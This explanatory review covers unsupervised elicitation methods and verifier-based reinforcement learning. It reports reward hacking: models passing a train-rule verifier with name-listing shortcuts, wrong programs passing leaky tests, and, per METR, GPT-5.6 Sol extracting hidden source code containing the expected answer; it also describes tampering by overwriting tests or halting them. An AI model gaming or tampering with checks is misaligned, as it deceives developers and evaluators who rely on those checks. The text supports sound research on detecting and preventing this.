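The supplied labels are the benchmark's correct answers in the first two rows and one person's judgement per example in the third. The comparison with CCS doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model and CCS trains only a probe. The most relevant result for questions beyond human ability may come from a task in which the model guessed which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM scored about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while people scored 60%.

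Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Another learned reward model did the scoring, so the scores don't reflect anything that model fails to detect.

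Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It excludes arbitrary rules such as coin tosses, which a model can't predict from other examples. But "agrees with Alice" is a single concept too, so labels that follow it should also predict one another. Wen and colleagues also show that ICM can miss the intended rule. They tested it on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

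### What a professor said

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on less convenient data. In place of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide. They tested no methods that fine-tune the model, as ICM does. Bootstrapped prompting is one of the simpler methods from Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues' *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a study of which parts of ICM matter. According to Canavan and colleagues, it produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

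In one test, methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct after the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the view that the most prominent distractions reduce accuracy the most. Normalising by cluster did not appreciably improve results when the prompt mentioned the professor.

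A more natural test used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was a weighted vote among many PCA directions, but it failed on a dataset of online comments, where its predictions matched toxicity instead of the feature the prompt asked for. Training a probe on easy labelled examples, such as which of two numbers is larger, did not reliably solve the problem either, with or without the CCS loss.

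Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. If every solution in the training set is correct, the true texts are always the ones that end with the word "True", so normalisation should remove both distinctions. CCS and PCA did get worse in that case. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but both methods then did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

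*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also describes a test that mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, but every method that had no labels for this data was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, a rule that passes its tests as well as truth does. Bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

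Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct labels. If someone used such a method to find out whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they would have no labels, and a probe that had learned the wrong feature could still have a low loss.

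## Do language models trained against automatic checkers exploit what the checkers miss?

Developers also use tests to train language models, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a question. A program called a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely.

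A common training rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives answer i in a group the score

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

where r_i is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the model writes eight answers. Two are correct, two are wrong but pass anyway, and the verifier rejects the other four. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so all four accepted answers score +1 and the rejected ones score −1. Training therefore encourages the two accepted errors exactly as much as the two correct answers. If the group had contained no correct answer, the errors would have received all the encouragement.

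### Rules and lists

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task in which the model has to work out a general rule from examples. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that captures the underlying pattern. Their smallest example has two trains:

- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. It is eastbound.
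- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. It is westbound.

A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the task and checks that each gets the right label. But the answer "train0 is eastbound" also passes this check, although it is useless for any other train.

Helff and colleagues therefore built a second verifier, which renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties the same. In the example, train0 and car0 become t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 become t2 and c2. The verifier then applies the model's original answer, unchanged, to the renamed trains.

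| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it carries a red car. | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound. | Pass | Fail |
| A train is eastbound if it carries car0. | Pass | Fail |

The first answer still labels t1 eastbound because t1 has a red car. The other two mention names that no longer exist, so they don't label any train eastbound. Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. GPT-5 produced a longer version of the third answer, which has the form of a rule but just lists individual cars.

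Renaming the trains changes nothing that the designer cares about, so a correct answer must still be correct afterward, and that requirement serves as a test. Symmetry played the opposite role in image editing, where flipping a picture changed something the designer cared about without affecting the test results.

A similar test would catch some bad image editors. Moving a shape down three pixels and then recolouring it should give the same picture as recolouring it first. If the editor also flips the picture, a shape at vertical position y ends up at 32 − y. Moving the shape before the edit puts it at 32 − (y + 3) = 29 − y, and moving it afterwards puts it at 35 − y, so the editor fails. An editor that turns a triangle upside down without changing its position would still pass.

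The renaming test has the same kind of gap because it only excludes answers that depend on names. A model could list a full description of each eastbound train, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one". If no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, the list would pass both verifiers without being a general rule.

### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty bands. The table shows some of the results. A task counts as solved if the answer passes with the new names. Whether the GPT models' training included RLVR is the researchers' assumption.

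| Model | RLVR | Hardest tasks solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
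| GPT-5 chat | Presumed not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 |

The eight models without RLVR produced no shortcuts, even though they failed most of the hardest tasks and so had plenty of opportunity. The Ministral models had less opportunity, because only about half of their answers had valid syntax. Four of the six models with RLVR produced shortcuts. The other two, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, produced none, so Helff and colleagues' description of the behaviour as systematic in RLVR models is too strong for Olmo 3. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13 shortcuts.

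Shortcuts were much more common on harder tasks. GPT-5 nano took almost three quarters of the shortcuts, so the overall trend mostly reflects one small model. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts, but the share of the hardest tasks it solved also rose from 8% to 44%.

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the verifier, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the original verifier and the other with the renaming verifier. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both verifiers on a scale that goes up to 10.

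For the copy trained with the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score from the original verifier then kept rising while the score from the renaming verifier levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. For the other copy, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, although it comes from one model and one kind of task.

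### When the tests have natural gaps

The verifier for the trains had a loophole that worked on every task, whereas the test suites that developers use for code have more scattered gaps. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training, and set the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same tasks. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the generated ones. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, and then with two other small models.

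The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the copy trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on tasks held back from training. The upper 95% confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the acceptable limit. The inflated reward therefore had little or no measurable effect on ability.

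Some wrong programs were nevertheless rewarded. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.6% of them to be truly wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

Training didn't make such programs more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either, though for one of them the analysis would probably have missed a rise of four points. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made and that training didn't teach them new ones.

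A separate analysis of held-out tasks with leaky tests gave inconsistent results. Training on the original tests left the Qwen model 1.6 points behind on these tasks and one of the other models 1.4 points ahead.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors. Their explanation for the different results is that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger its mistakes.

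Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at random with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at random with probability ρ⁻. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, a difference of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, the difference is 0.7, so training still favours correct answers but with a weaker signal. In one of the surveyed studies, a model reached 72.0% accuracy on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

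A model can learn to exploit errors of this kind when they are tied to some feature of the answer, but not when they are random. In controlled arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier wrongly accepted answers with the feature "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a feature earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

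Listing labels works on every training task, so a model that learns the trick can use it on all of them, whereas a wrong program that happens to pass three tests probably helps with only one task. This may well explain the difference between the two studies, but Zhang's models were also smaller, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### When accepted errors take over

Moya and colleagues worked out when the share of errors among accepted answers grows. For correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability that the model produces an answer of that kind. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are errors. If training follows the average reward in very small steps, q grows exactly when

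(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and, for given gradients, grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

The simplest case is one question with three possible answers, one of each kind, where the model applies a softmax to a separate parameter for each answer. The first term is then −1 and |s_H − s_G|² is 2, so the condition becomes q > 1/2. If the model starts with a 30% chance of giving the accepted error and a 20% chance of giving the correct answer, the error's share grows, but it shrinks if those two probabilities are swapped. In a real network, different answers depend on the same parameters, so the threshold can be higher or lower.

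In a simulation, Moya and colleagues found that correctness fell throughout training when errors made up half of the accepted answers at the start. When errors started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they started at 10%, it rose. Zhang found a share of about 15% that didn't grow, which is compatible with this, although nobody measured the two terms in those runs.

The record of training can't warn the designer that this is happening, because it would be the same if every accepted answer were correct.

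### Auditing some of the answers

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Like an anchor pair, it uses knowledge from outside the tests, but it needs only a verdict on the model's answer, not the correct answer.

Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training step. They calculate the change to the model that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would alter the verifier's overall acceptance rate. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Since the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability that the adjustment takes away from accepted errors goes to correct answers. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover the errors that the model makes, but partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors are similar to the rest.

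Researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

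The experiment made the error very easy to learn, because every prompt contained it and the model had already trained on examples of it. The error was also easy to audit, since a program can check digits perfectly. Occasional use of a perfect verifier was less effective in the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe. The verifier had to be used at every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered the error.

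### Planting defects

It is better to find a verifier's mistakes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends stress-testing verifiers first, and gives examples of short, realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in a response whatever follows it. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward bad programs. On tasks with such answers, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

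The check requires a better set of tests to compare with. Without one, a designer can plant known defects and see which ones the existing tests catch. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, did this for two-player games that one language model writes and another trains on. The game program determines the winner, and that result is the reward, so a bug in the program is a verifier error.

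Most of the tests used by Li and colleagues replay games from the same random seed with the same moves and compare the results. They also have a second language model write its own version of each game from the same description, without seeing the first version, and they reject the game if the two versions ever produce different results. Four of the seven tests never rejected a newly written game, which could mean that the games had no such faults or that the tests couldn't detect them. To find out, they planted 30 defects in three games they knew to be sound.

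| Planted defect | Number | Caught by replay tests | Caught by the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser swapped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewards don't sum to zero | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Game never ends | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names of moves corrupted | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opponent's hidden information revealed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A rule change has no effect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No trade is worth making | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result depends on how the game is displayed | 3 | 3 | 0 |

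The swapped verdict passes every replay test because it is wrong in the same way everywhere. The rewards still sum to zero, the game still ends, and differently displayed versions still agree. Only the second version of the game reveals that the wrong player is winning. A truth probe that labels every true statement false passes its consistency tests for the same reason.

The second version can't reveal a misreading that both models share. Li and colleagues compared ten accepted games with their descriptions by hand, and eight matched exactly. Of the other two, one added an ending that the description had left open, and one rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. Planting defects measures the tests only against faults that somebody thought to plant.

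The method would also work for image editors. A designer using computer-generated shapes can write a short program that recolours a shape and flips the picture whenever the colour changes, then run the tests on the program's output. A loss of zero would show that the tests fail to detect the flip, before any network had trained on them.

### Tampering

In all these cases, the verifier runs as written and accepts an answer it shouldn't. A model that tampers with its tests instead interferes with the checking, for instance by overwriting the tests or forcing the program to stop before they finish.

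Exploits of any kind can make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.
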